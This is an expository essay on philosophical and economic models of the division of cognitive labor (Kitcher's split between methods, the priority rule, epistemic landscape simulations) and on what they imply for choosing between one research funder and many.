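# Division of cognitive labor and network epistemology models applied to research funding

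## The question of one allocator or many

The division of cognitive labor is how a research community spreads its effort over rival methods, theories or projects. Philosophers of science and economists have built formal models of it since 1990. Network epistemology, a related field, models how the links between researchers affect what a community comes to believe. Both are relevant to organizing research funding.

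Suppose a young field has a fixed budget of $10 million a year, which could go through one expert funder or through five separate funders with $2 million each. If nobody knows yet which line of work will matter, which arrangement is more likely to fund it? AI safety, a small field with one dominant philanthropic funder, faces this choice now. The same choice arises wherever there is an allocator, meaning whoever decides which research gets money, whether a foundation, an agency, a panel or a single grantmaker.

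### Effort in an unsettled field

Scientists decide what to work on based on their own results, their colleagues' findings, and the prospect of grants, prizes and prestige. These choices produce a division of effort that nobody planned, as Weisberg pointed out in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010).

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can benefit from dividing its effort even when one approach looks better than the rest. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be large enough to move the continents, and Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift seemed refuted. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing it anyway. Kitcher argued that even if every geologist was right to rate drift the worse theory, geology was better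 off because some of them kept working on it. This example is a little too easy because drift won in the end, and Kitcher's other case is fairer. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, the substance that chemists had once thought burning bodies give off, after nearly everyone else had abandoned it. Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher still thinks it was no bad thing for chemistry that a handful of people kept trying to make the old theory work.

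Economists and computer scientists describe the same tension as one between exploration (trying options of unknown value) and exploitation (working on the option that now looks best). Most untried options turn out worse than the current favorite, so the losses from exploration are easy to see. The loss from exploiting too early is harder to notice because a community that never tries the better method doesn't find out that it was better.

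The tension is sharpest in a preparadigmatic field, whose members do not yet agree on its main problems, methods or standards of success. The concept comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a body of accepted achievements from which they learn which problems matter and what a solution looks like. Students of electricity in the early eighteenth century had no shared paradigm, and there were nearly as many theories of electricity as leading experimenters.

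Referees in a mature field disagree about whether a project will succeed, but in a preparadigmatic field they also disagree about what would count as success, so they have no agreed standard for which option now looks best. An allocator therefore has reason to explore widely and to distrust any single judge. The same disagreement makes promising lines of research hard to tell from hopeless ones, and much of the money spent on variety will probably be wasted.

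### Purses, judgments and approaches

Calls for "more funders" or "more diversity" often conflate three quantities: the number of purses, or separate pots of money; the number of judgments, or times somebody assesses a line of work independently; and the number of approaches, or lines of work that receive money. Five foundations that all consult the same two advisers have five purses but little more than one judgment among them. If one foundation gives five program officers their own budgets and no veto over each other, it has one purse but about five judgments.

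A single funder can deliberately support many approaches, as the US government did with Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine program. *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (Perna, 2021), by the program's chief operating officer, describes a plan for two vaccine candidates on each of four platform technologies, with six vaccines moving forward in parallel, so that the program could survive a failure of safety, efficacy, manufacturing or scheduling in one of them. By January 30, 2021, five of the six had entered phase 3 trials and two, both mRNA vaccines, had emergency authorization, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (GAO, 2021), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. Funding only mRNA vaccines would have done about as well up to that date, but nobody could have known that when the program began in May 2020.

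The atomic bomb project went through a similar stage. According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, a program review in May 1942 found no front runner and recommended pursuing three methods of separating uranium isotopes, along with the pile that was to make plutonium, as fast as possible. General Leslie Groves took over that September and soon dropped one of the three, the centrifuge. A single funder thus supported several approaches but also narrowed them quickly. Both programs had a sharply defined goal and a clear test of success, which a preparadigmatic field lacks. Both are also famous partly because they worked, so they show that one allocator can fund many approaches, but not how often one does.

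The same pandemic also provides the opposite case, in which many trials crowded around two related drugs. Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*, searched the main US trial registry on June 8, 2020 and found 674 active or planned COVID-19 trials, of which 143 tested chloroquine or its relative hydroxychloroquine. Prevention trials recruiting only in the United States planned to enroll 100,746 participants, 86,950 of them (86 percent) in chloroquine trials. A worldwide count of the first 100 days, *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that 110 of 689 trials were studying hydroxychloroquine. By February 2021 a Cochrane review had found that the drug had little or no effect on deaths and had advised against any further trials. *Exploring trial publication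 and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials* cites that review as an example of a question already answered.

These figures count trials, some of which will have shared a sponsor, so there were fewer than 143 funders. Some repetition was also useful. But dozens of similar trials compete for the same patients and, as Kouzy and colleagues warned, raise the odds that one of them comes out positive by chance. A later review, *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic*, describes a "hype train phenomenon" and attributes it to a lack of coordination, though this is more an assumption than a finding. Teams that interpret the same early evidence in the same way will crowd into the same approach without any conspiracy or central order, however many teams there are.

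Several funders who judge independently are more likely than one to back the right line of work. Suppose each funder backs a single line and has a 30 percent chance of picking the one that matters. One funder with the whole $10 million then picks it 30 percent of the time, and so do five funders who copy one another. If the five judge independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so at least one of them funds it about 83 percent of the time.

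Yet the average sum that reaches the right line is the same in all three cases, $3 million. Independence only makes the line more likely to get some money and less likely to get all of it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the first $2 million can achieve. If the first dollars do the most good, the five independent funders do much better. If the work can't be done without a $10 million laboratory, the single funder does much better, because all five independent funders would have to pick the right line, which happens about once in 400 tries.

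The single funder can also back its own five favorite lines, though it then cannot fund a line that it ranks sixth. The chance that its top five include the right line may be more or less than 83 percent.

### From Peirce to Kitcher

In 1879, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the spending of research money as an economic problem in his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) calls it the first known use of modern economic technique on such a problem, less than a decade after economists had begun to reason about marginal quantities, the gain or cost of one more unit. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, goes further, suggesting that economics as a whole had produced no modern scientific research before the Note.

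Peirce later put the rule in plain words in *Economy of Research*. As knowledge of a subject grows more exact, its value rises more and more slowly and its cost faster and faster. So an investigator with a fixed fund should start with the most rewarding study and carry it on until it is only as rewarding as the start of the next, then carry on both at equal return until a third is worth starting, and so on. In modern notation, if U is the value of what a study yields and C is what it costs, the fund is well spent when

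dU₁/dC₁ = dU₂/dC₂ = dU₃/dC₃ = …

for every study under way. Variety comes out of this rule without anybody valuing variety for its own sake: returns diminish, so a second study becomes the better buy. Peirce also noticed that where one piece of knowledge can stand in for another, possession of the one makes the other less profitable, which is the situation of two rival methods for the same problem. But the rule is for a single bookkeeper who knows all the curves. The Note rests on the supposition that the investigator is after the truth, and Peirce remarked dryly that the economics are entirely different for people who are after personal distinction.

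Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, denied that any such bookkeeper could exist. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared research to a jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of the pieces will fit together. If one authority directs the helpers, the group can do no more than the person in charge. If they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, each can respond at once to what the others have just placed. Polanyi called this last arrangement coordination by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives. The analogy suits a science in which people can see that a piece fits, but it is less apt for a preparadigmatic field, where they argue over whether it fits and what the picture is.

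Polanyi's evidence against central planning is weaker than his argument. In 1945 the University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that British science might develop in balance. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. A year later a circular made seven recommendations for new schools of research, which the universities seem to have ignored. This is a single episode, told by an opponent of the plan, and the body involved could make recommendations but had no grants of its own to give for the purpose.

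Polanyi wrote that it does not matter whether grants come from few sources or many, so long as each follows scientific opinion, so it is a mistake to read the essay as a case for many funders. By scientific opinion Polanyi meant the standard that scientists come to share because each can judge work in neighboring specialties, whose members can judge the specialties next to theirs. Polanyi's republic of science therefore has many initiatives, any number of funders, and something close to one standard of judgment. Polanyi conceded that this standard is sometimes wrong and may then suppress original work for a time, but thought the risk worth taking because nothing else keeps out cranks and dabblers.

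Kuhn saw more use in disagreement. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he defended an earlier claim that proof cannot settle the choice between rival theories, and that lifelong resistance to a new theory therefore violates no scientific standard. Kitcher credits this essay with posing the problem of the division of labor. Kuhn makes a related argument in the postscript to the second edition of *Structure*, which *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2012) describes as one of his most profound and as regrettably neglected. Scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently. If they all applied one rule in the same way, they would all move to a new theory together or all stay with the old one. Because they differ, some move early and others hold out, which spreads the community's risk.

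In Kuhn's account, scientists take different approaches because their judgments differ. Kitcher showed in 1990 that this disagreement isn't necessary. The chemists in his model agree on every probability but still divide between two methods, because the less crowded one offers each of them a better chance at the prize.

Kitcher illustrated the community's side of the problem with a "philosopher-monarch" who has complete control of the scientific workforce and judges the merits of theories without error. Modeling a funder this way settles the question of one allocator or many in advance. The monarch can never do worse than a set of independent allocators, because the monarch could order any distribution they arrive at. Any case for several allocators has to rest on what the model leaves out, namely error, ignorance, and interests other than the truth.

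### What a model can establish

Weisberg sorts the models that followed into three families, each of which leaves out something different. In the models of Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens, researchers choose among a fixed set of projects and know both each project's odds of success and what everyone else is doing. In network models, researchers lack that full knowledge and differ only in whom they hear from, while the set of hypotheses and the pattern of links stay fixed. In landscape models, researchers with little knowledge search a large space of possible projects, and anyone who tries an approach is assumed, for simplicity, to find whatever there is to find.

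A model of this kind can refute a general claim. For example, many people would have accepted that a community must do well if every scientist in it reasons well, and one consistent counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute this. A model can also identify the conditions on which a result depends. In the $10 million example, the same five funders go from doing far better than one to doing far worse when only the cost of useful work changes.

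Algebra cannot show that such a mechanism operates in a given field. Kitcher limited his claim to "specifiable circumstances, albeit highly idealized". The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that sparsely connected communities of simulated researchers reach the truth more often than densely connected ones, though more slowly. That result is correct for the simulation, but applying it to a real field requires finding out whether the people in that field learn, and give up, in roughly the way the simulated researchers do. Weisberg similarly treats which divisions of labor are possible, and how well each would serve a community's goals, as theoretical questions. He considers how much overlap there is in the most successful research communities an empirical question, and leaves it mostly to psychologists and sociologists.

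In most of these models, researchers distribute themselves across projects by choosing what to work on. A funding allocator instead distributes money among people who already have plans, and who may change those plans, or only the wording of their proposals, once they work out what the allocator likes.

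## Splitting researchers between rival methods

Kitcher opened the 1990 paper with a fable. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence favors the phlogiston theory over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and an experiment at noon reverses the two figures. If every chemist chooses the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches as soon as the news spreads. Kitcher called this a badly run community because nobody works on a theory that is nearly as well supported as its rival.

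One reply is that chemists need not work on the theory they believe, so all of them can believe Lavoisier while some keep working on phlogiston. Kitcher objected that a chemist who cares only about ending up with true beliefs has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. The work makes sense only for a chemist who considers what the others are doing.

### The best split

To get exact results, Kitcher turned from theories to methods. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use crystallography (method I), working out the bonds from X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models (method II). They all agree that a chemist working alone has a better chance with crystallography, so they all use it, and the problem remains unsolved.

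Let there be N chemists. The return function p(n) of a method is the probability that it delivers the answer when n people use it. Kitcher requires it to start at zero, to rise with n, and to level off at a ceiling, which is the method's chance of success with unlimited labor. The ceiling is p₁ for crystallography and p₂ for model building. The simplest function of this kind is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

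where k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. The first few people add the most. (There are exceptions to the rule that more people always help. If the method is to watch shy animals, a crowd of observers will spoil it.)

Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods never both deliver. The community's chance of success is then p₁(n) + p₂(N − n). It is highest at the point where moving one more person across makes no difference, so that

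p₁ke^(−kn) = p₂ke^(−k(N − n))

and therefore

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

If 20 chemists all use crystallography, with k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, they find the structure with probability 0.43. The formula gives n = 12.6, and the best split in whole people is 13 and 7, with probability 0.51. Any split between 10–10 and 16–4 comes within two percentage points of the best one.

The size of the field matters more. Dividing researchers between the methods helps only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. With five chemists instead of 20, this condition fails, and all five should use crystallography because they are too few to exhaust the better method. A field can therefore be too small to diversify, at least when the first people on a method contribute the most.

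Kitcher calls the best split the community optimum and compares it with the split that results when each chemist rationally chooses the method more likely to succeed. A chemist who knows nothing about the others compares p₁(1) with p₂(1). One who knows that r people already use crystallography and s people build models compares p₁(r + 1) with p₂(s + 1). If the 20 chemists enter an empty field one at a time, they all choose crystallography under either rule. Kitcher doubts that real scientists are altruistic enough to choose whatever is best for the community, so he doesn't build that motive into his definition of a rational scientist, though doing so would close the gap between individual choice and the optimum. The philosopher-monarch closes it by assigning seven people to build models, regardless of their own preferences.

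### Chemists who want the prize

In a neighboring country, the chemists care only about a prize for whoever finds the structure. Everyone on the successful method has the same chance of winning it, so a chemist's own chance is p(n)/n. Kitcher compares this to a lottery in which each new ticket holder dilutes the others. A crystallographer will switch to model building if

p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n.

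With the numbers above, the greedy chemists settle at 16 crystallographers and 4 model builders. A crystallographer who switched methods would lower their chance of the prize from 2.49 to 2.36 percent, and a model builder who switched would lower theirs from 2.47 to 2.40 percent, so nobody wants to move. The community succeeds with probability 0.50, which is far better than the high-minded chemists do and nearly as good as the result under the monarch.

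Slightly too many prize-seekers still choose crystallography, because they consider the average return on a method, while the monarch considers what one more person adds. If one model builder switches to crystallography when the split is at its best, their own chance of the prize rises from 2.2 to 2.7 percent, but the community's chance of success falls by about 0.3 percentage points. The newcomer gains mostly at the expense of the other crystallographers.

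Kitcher estimates the number of prize-seekers who end up on method 1 with the formula n* = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), which a footnote limits to methods whose chances of success rise quickly as people join. Applied to slower methods, the formula makes competition for credit look better than it is. For the 20 chemists it gives 12.5, almost exactly the best split, but 16 actually choose method 1.

The same arithmetic applies to funders. Suppose five funders each support four chemists, each funder backs one method, and each wants credit for funding the discovery. Four funders end up backing crystallography and one backs model building, so the chemists are again split 16 and 4. A sole funder gets the credit whichever method succeeds, so even one that wants credit has reason to choose the split of 13 and 7.

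### When everyone makes the same mistake

This assumes that everyone knows the true values of p₁ and p₂. If everyone instead believes they are 0.6 and 0.05, while the true values are still 0.5 and 0.3, the formula gives an n above 20, so the planner puts all 20 chemists on crystallography. The prize-seekers all go there too, because a lone model builder would expect almost nothing. Either way, the shared error lowers the true chance of success back to 0.43.

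With a milder mistake, it does matter who decides:

| What everyone believes (p₁, p₂) | Planner's split | True chance | Prize-seekers' split | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3 (correct) | 13–7 | 0.51 | 16–4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 15–5 | 0.51 | 20–0 | 0.43 |
| 0.6, 0.05 | 20–0 | 0.43 | 20–0 | 0.43 |

The planner in this example gives up on model building only when crystallography seems more than 7.4 times as promising, whereas the prize-seekers give up on it at 2.2 times. This favors a single allocator, provided that the allocator cares more about finding the answer than about having picked the favorite.

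Errors that differ from person to person can instead spread scientists across methods. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's observation that scientists often disagree about which method is more likely to work, which may produce plenty of variety even if they all care only about the truth. If seven of the 20 chemists happen to overrate model building and everyone follows their own judgment, the group reaches the best split by mistake. Viola adds that scientists could also all agree on the wrong method, which would be worse.

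### Critical mass and the laboratory chief

Some methods hardly work at all until enough people use them. Kitcher represents this with an S-shaped return function borrowed from population biology, which rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(3n² − 2n³/kN)/k²N² for n < kN

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ for n ≥ kN.

Here k has a different meaning. It is the share of the workforce that a method needs to reach its ceiling, so a large k means a slow method. If k is below one half, the community has enough people to bring both methods to their ceilings, and every split that does so is equally good. If k is between one half and one, the community can bring only one method to its ceiling. It may still do best to divide and leave both below their ceilings, because the last people to join a method that is near its ceiling add almost nothing. If k is one or more, everybody should work on the better method.

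When everyone uses the same method, a community may not reach a better split unless several people switch together. In one example, 100 chemists choose between two methods that need 20 people each (k = 0.2), with the same ceilings as before. If all 100 use crystallography, they succeed with probability 0.5 and each has a 0.5 percent chance of the prize. One person who switched to building models would have only a 0.2 percent chance, so nobody switches alone. If three people switched together, each would have a 0.6 percent chance. Others would then follow until about 63 chemists used crystallography and 37 built models, at which point both methods reach their ceilings and the community succeeds with probability 0.8.

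Large communities get stuck on one method more easily than small ones. Among 20 chemists with methods that need four people each, one who switched methods would raise their chance of winning the prize from 2.5 to 4.7 percent, and so would switch even if nobody else did. In a large community, one person adds too little to the critical mass to make switching alone worthwhile, and staying still offers some chance of the prize.

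Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who changes methods and takes the graduate students along. He concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. A funder can do the same by paying for whole teams, but one that gives small, separately judged grants to single researchers will have trouble starting anything that needs a team. The result supports having allocators above a certain size. Five funders could each be large enough, and a sole funder that spreads its money thinly could still fail. Kitcher doesn't discuss what happens if the director is wrong, but a director with this power can also keep a group on a method that its members would individually have left.

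### Rival theories

The model of methods assumes that people will recognize the right answer when they see it. This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, but not for a theory whose merits are still in dispute, so Kitcher built a separate version for theories. Two theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, which add up to one, and q₁ is slightly larger. If everybody works on the favorite, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false, so it can expect (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount u₂ when the true theory overcomes its present difficulties and the false one, after a fair trial, does not. Otherwise it gains nothing. Let p be the probability that a true theory with enough people working on it overcomes its difficulties. Then, if there are enough people to give both theories a full trial, dividing is better when

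pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

In the fable, the two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. If p is one half, dividing is better as long as u₂ is more than 4 percent of u₁. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 instead, u₂ would have to be larger than u₁, which the model rules out, so everybody should work on the more probable theory. Vanity can also help, because scientists who want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory will, under similar conditions, divide in proportion to the probabilities q₁ and q₂.

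The argument assumes that only a true theory ever overcomes all its difficulties, which Kitcher admits is very optimistic. In practice, a clever defender can keep a false theory looking plausible. Without an agreed standard of success, a preparadigmatic field could divide its effort exactly as the model recommends and end up with two camps that each consider their own theory vindicated.

### Paying for priority

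Kitcher took the prize for granted, but Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, asked why science awards it in such a peculiar way. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, by Rubin and Schneider, quotes his two-part definition of the priority rule: scientists earn rewards only for actual achievement, whatever their effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. A team that finishes a week late therefore earns nothing, which seems harsh. Strevens explains the rule as a way to allocate resources among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible.

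Strevens compares reward schemes. Under the one he calls Marge, scientists are rewarded in proportion to how much each adds to their own program's probability of success. Under Priority, whoever succeeds first takes the whole reward. Marge would be ideal for Kitcher's 20 chemists, who would settle into a split of exactly 13 and 7 between the two methods. This is because Kitcher assumed that the methods never both succeed, which makes the community's chance of success the sum of the two methods' chances.

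Usually both can succeed. If the programs succeed independently with probabilities s₁ and s₂, the chance that at least one does is

s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂

and the last term is there because finding the same thing twice is worth no more than finding it once. Marge ignores this term. It pays people for raising the chance of a success that may turn out to be redundant.

Rubin and Schneider use an example with 100 scientists, where s₁ = n/(n + 10) and s₂ = (100 − n)/(150 − n). The best split is 70 on the stronger program and 30 on the weaker. Under Marge, about 39 would work on the stronger program, because the weaker one still has more room for improvement. Under Priority, a program earns nothing when its rival succeeds first. This hurts the weaker program more, so people move toward the stronger one. How many move depends on how often the stronger program is first when both succeed. If scientists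 share their program's expected reward according to what each adds, about 43 choose the stronger program when both are equally likely to be first, and about 82 when the stronger one is always first. So Priority corrects Marge in the right direction here, but it can stop well short of the best split or go past it. The possible gain is also small, since even the Marge split succeeds with probability 0.91, compared with 0.92 for the best one.

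Strevens's claim applies only when a second success adds little benefit, as when a second team finds the structure of the same molecule. A second COVID-19 vaccine, however, added a good deal because it provided insurance against problems with the first. In such cases, the priority rule rewards the second program too little.

Rubin and Schneider also doubt that credit reliably goes to whoever is first. In their simulation, news of a discovery spreads through a network of 100 scientists, each of whom credits the first discoverer they hear of, and older, better-connected scientists tend to win. When a member of the group that entered the field early and a later entrant made the same discovery at the same time, the early entrant won the credit about 42 percent of the time and lost it about 17 percent of the time, with the rest tied. Newcomers then chose programs partly by where people like them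 had been getting credit. The community began at the best split of 70 and 30 but soon drifted away from it. This is only a simulation, but an allocator that funds people on their reputations would reproduce any such distortion in credit.

### What researchers and funders would have to know

The prize-seeking chemists know each method's return function and how many people are using it. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) argue that real scientists know neither, and they test what happens without this knowledge.

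In one simulation, 500 scientists were scattered over a surface on which distance represented the difficulty of communicating. Each scientist saw what others within a certain radius were doing, then chose between an easier and a harder project under the Marge scheme. When everyone could see everyone, most worked on the harder project, as they should have with so many people available. When the radius was halved, so that each saw roughly 185 others, the majority moved to the easier project. When each saw about 60 or fewer, nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who see few colleagues all believe that the easier project is short of people, so they all choose it.

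This matters at least as much for funders. Suppose five funders each support four of the 20 chemists. Each funder knows the true return functions, wants only the answer, and plans as though its own four grantees were the whole field. Four people are too few to exhaust crystallography, so every funder puts all four there. All 20 chemists end up on crystallography and none on the other method, the same bad result the high-minded chemists reached. If the funders publish their grants and take turns deciding, they reach a split of 13 and 7 without merging their budgets.

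Muldoon and Weisberg's other test let scientists disagree about how easy the projects were. The true values were 0.02 and 0.03, and each scientist's belief varied at random around them. The damage was much smaller in this test. With a standard deviation of 0.01, half of the lower value, 2.5 percent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, and with one of 0.02, 7 percent did. The figure rose to nearly 12 percent when one project was much easier than the other. Muldoon and Weisberg count this as another failure of the model, but it could equally suggest that the model tolerates a fair amount of disagreement. Many of the errors canceled because the beliefs were right on average, and the simulation did not include a mistake shared by all the scientists.

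When scientists both had less information and disagreed more, the two distortions sometimes offset each other, which Muldoon and Weisberg rightly treat as luck. They are most skeptical about the priority rule. Poor information already leads too many scientists to choose the project that is easier or more likely to succeed, and the rule leads even more to choose it, perhaps until nobody works on the less promising one.

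They also question what a return function measures. Phlogiston chemistry never had any chance of explaining chemical reactions, and the program that took DNA to be the molecule of heredity was always going to succeed. A probability of 0.3 can then only be a bet, and people bet differently, especially when all the concepts are new and there is no track record. This is a strong objection to the claim that scientists will divide themselves well without guidance, but a weaker one to using the model for planning, since an allocator can only bet anyway.

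Kitcher anticipated this objection and replied that philosophers who study evidence routinely use exact numbers to represent a scientist's rough sense that one theory is better supported than another. He argued that the model does the same for the ordinary sense that too many people are using a method, or that a method will fail without a critical mass. Muldoon and Weisberg answer that people who agree on the ranking can still disagree on the numbers, and that small changes to the model can change its results qualitatively. For planning in the 20-chemist example, Kitcher's argument is stronger. Every split between 10–10 and 16–4 is nearly as good as the best, so a rough judgment is enough as long as it doesn't lead anyone to abandon a method altogether. Rough judgments are riskier when a method needs a critical mass, because a planner who underestimates it will fund people who achieve almost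 nothing.

Shaw (2018) raises a more radical objection in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*. Drawing on Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher best known for arguing that science has no fixed method, Shaw argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's models depend on predicting the content of future research, and that nobody can do this. Shaw outlines an alternative in which a lottery decides who gets funded.

If Shaw is right, p₁ and p₂ are guesswork. But a funder who knows nothing about them can still use the model by treating the two as equal and dividing the workforce in half. For the 20 chemists, the result is less than one percentage point worse than with the best split. A lottery among applicants would not produce an even division, though, because it removes the shared errors of reviewers but not those of applicants. If 90 percent of applicants propose crystallography, about 90 percent of the winners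 will be crystallographers.

### Methods that depend on each other

The very important molecule clearly stands for DNA, but the real history doesn't fit the story well. Nickelsen (2021) points out in *Cooperative Division of Cognitive Labour* that James Watson and Francis Crick took up model building because they lacked the skills for crystallography, not as a calculated long shot. Their model also relied on crystallographic data, which Nickelsen says they had stolen from Rosalind Franklin. Model building's chance of success therefore depended on how many people were doing crystallography, and a return function that counts only the model builders leaves this out. If a planner had moved all the crystallographers to model building, that method would probably have stopped working.

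Nickelsen's own case is the study of photosynthesis. Between the 1840s and the 1910s, German chemists proposed a series of rival accounts of how plants turn carbon dioxide into carbohydrates, and they freely borrowed parts of each other's schemes. Around 1960, several laboratories in Britain, the United States, the Netherlands and Germany found evidence that photosynthesis involves two separate light reactions. Researchers divided the labor, but no single method won, and it is hard to say who discovered the two reactions and should get the prize.

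The German chemists' approaches also varied less than they appeared to. Adolf von Baeyer suggested in 1870 that plants first make formaldehyde and then build carbohydrates from it, and all the later models that Nickelsen describes adopted this step, which was wrong. An allocator who funded all of these chemists would have supported several approaches but had no protection against their shared error.

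People can't move between methods as freely as the model assumes, either. Viola takes up Goldman's further point that researchers have different skills and may be unable to switch even for money. Some switches take weeks of retraining and others take months, and some scientists never switch. Viola concludes that the division of labor is largely settled when people are trained and hired, and that it then tends to persist because followers of a school usually hire others from it. A funder that wants seven model builders in ten years may have to start training them now.

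Goldman also objected that Kitcher had overlooked the funding agency, the nearest thing modern science has to a monarch. Viola's example is the Human Brain Project, a flagship program of the European Commission that aimed to simulate a brain on computers, starting from single neurons. In July 2014 nearly 800 scientists signed an open letter of protest. They worried, among other things, that the project was pushing out research that starts from the functions of the whole brain. According to Shaw, many approaches that did not use computation lost their funding. The choice of method resembles the one between tinker toys and photographs, except that a funder made it for all the researchers.

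All of these models start from a list of existing methods. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that developing new theories draws on the same labor as working on old ones, so a community that puts everyone to work on existing theories will never produce a new one. It also reports a finding by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf that if a theory becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, the community can get stuck with an inferior theory, and the diversity in Kitcher's model may not last.

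In the unified model, the expected value of contributing to a theory is (A + 1)^α/(P + 1), where A is the number of people working on it, P is the number of contributions already made, and α measures how much people gain from working on the same theory. A theory becomes more rewarding as more people work on it and less rewarding as contributions accumulate. Starting a new theory always has a value of 1, so scientists begin to leave when the old theories are nearly exhausted, and the community goes through cycles of concentration and renewal. The model therefore includes invention, but simplifies it by assuming that anyone can start a new theory at any time for the same fixed return. In real research, some new ideas are close to existing work and others are far from anything people have tried.

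## Searching a space of possible projects, with and without a central funder

In an epistemic landscape, each point is a possible project, similar projects lie close together, and the height of a point is the value of the project's result. Nobody knows the heights in advance. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) introduced the idea to model research topics about as broad as the subject of a specialized conference. Each point in its model combines a research question, the instruments used, the method of analyzing the data and the background theories used to interpret the data.

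In Kitcher's example, scientists race to find the structure of a very important molecule, and the race ends when somebody finds it. In a landscape model, a success usually leaves more to find nearby. Weisberg and Muldoon give the example of synthetic biology, where one group made new DNA nucleotides, another built them into a strand of DNA, and a third computed the stability and electronic properties of the new molecules.

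### Controls, followers and mavericks

The landscape is a 101 by 101 grid of approaches, with two hills of valuable approaches on a plain of worthless ones. Simulated scientists start at random places on the plain and move one step at a time. Research costs nothing, and whoever tries an approach always learns its true value.

Weisberg and Muldoon gave each scientist in their model one of three rules. A control ignores everyone else. It keeps going in one direction while the value rises, and when the value falls it steps back and picks a new direction at random. When the value stays the same, it usually stays put, with a 2 percent chance of moving in a random direction. A follower looks at the eight neighboring approaches and moves to the best one already tried, if that beats its current approach. Otherwise it moves to an untried neighbor, and it stops when none is left. A maverick prefers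 untried neighbors and turns back only after a step that lowers the value.

| | Controls | Followers | Mavericks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which 10 scientists found both summits | 95% | 0% | 99% |
| Average time to find both, when they did | 6,075 steps | – | 80 steps |
| Share of valuable approaches that 400 scientists tried | 24% after 500 steps | 17% after 1,000 steps | 90% after 200 steps |

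Followers, who learn from their colleagues, do worse than scientists who ignore everyone else. Most followers never reach a hill because they circle around each other's trails or even their own.

Weisberg and Muldoon also simulated groups containing both mavericks and followers. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the share of valuable approaches tried from 7 to 15 percent, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 17 to 28 percent. They concluded that mavericks stimulate followers by opening up paths for them. These figures are weak evidence for that, because ten mavericks alone reached 12 percent in the same 500 steps, which is more than the gain in either group. Replacing between 2 and 10 percent of 400 followers with mavericks gave better evidence. It tripled and then quadrupled the number of approaches tried, although that count includes worthless approaches.

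These results don't favor a mixture over a community made up entirely of mavericks. Weisberg and Muldoon recommend a mixture because they assume mavericks cost more, since mavericks cannot borrow their neighbors' techniques and equipment. That assumption is plausible, but the simulation doesn't include costs.

### Corrections to the model

Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, pointed out that followers spend much of their time repeating other people's work, which doesn't benefit the community and which few real scientists would want to do. In Thoma's model, everyone therefore avoids repetition. Explorers move away from what others have done, and extractors look for an untried approach as close as possible to the best result they know of.

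With 40 agents on a similar landscape, the result depended on how far the agents could see and move. When they were limited to neighboring approaches, explorers alone did best for most of the run. After 50 rounds, explorers alone had found 15 percent of the total value, compared with 8 percent for an even mixture and 1 percent for extractors alone. Extractors could not cross the trails explorers left, so they got trapped in areas with no value. Thoma suspects that this is an artifact of the landscape having only two dimensions.

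At ranges of three steps or more, some mixture of explorers and extractors did better than either type alone at every point Thoma recorded. At a range of ten steps, a group with 40 percent explorers had found 77 percent of the value after 100 rounds, compared with 64 percent for extractors alone and 39 percent for explorers alone. Explorers found the hills and extractors worked through them, which is the division of labor Weisberg and Muldoon had been looking for. Thoma considers these medium ranges the most realistic, because a round represents about a month of work and scientists surely know of projects more than a month away from their own.

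When everyone could see and reach the whole landscape, performance fell again. The extractors all gathered around the best result so far and neglected the other hill. After 300 rounds, the best mixture had found 79 percent of the value, while the best groups with medium ranges had found nearly all of it. A funder that knows the whole field and always funds work close to the latest success would probably make the same mistake.

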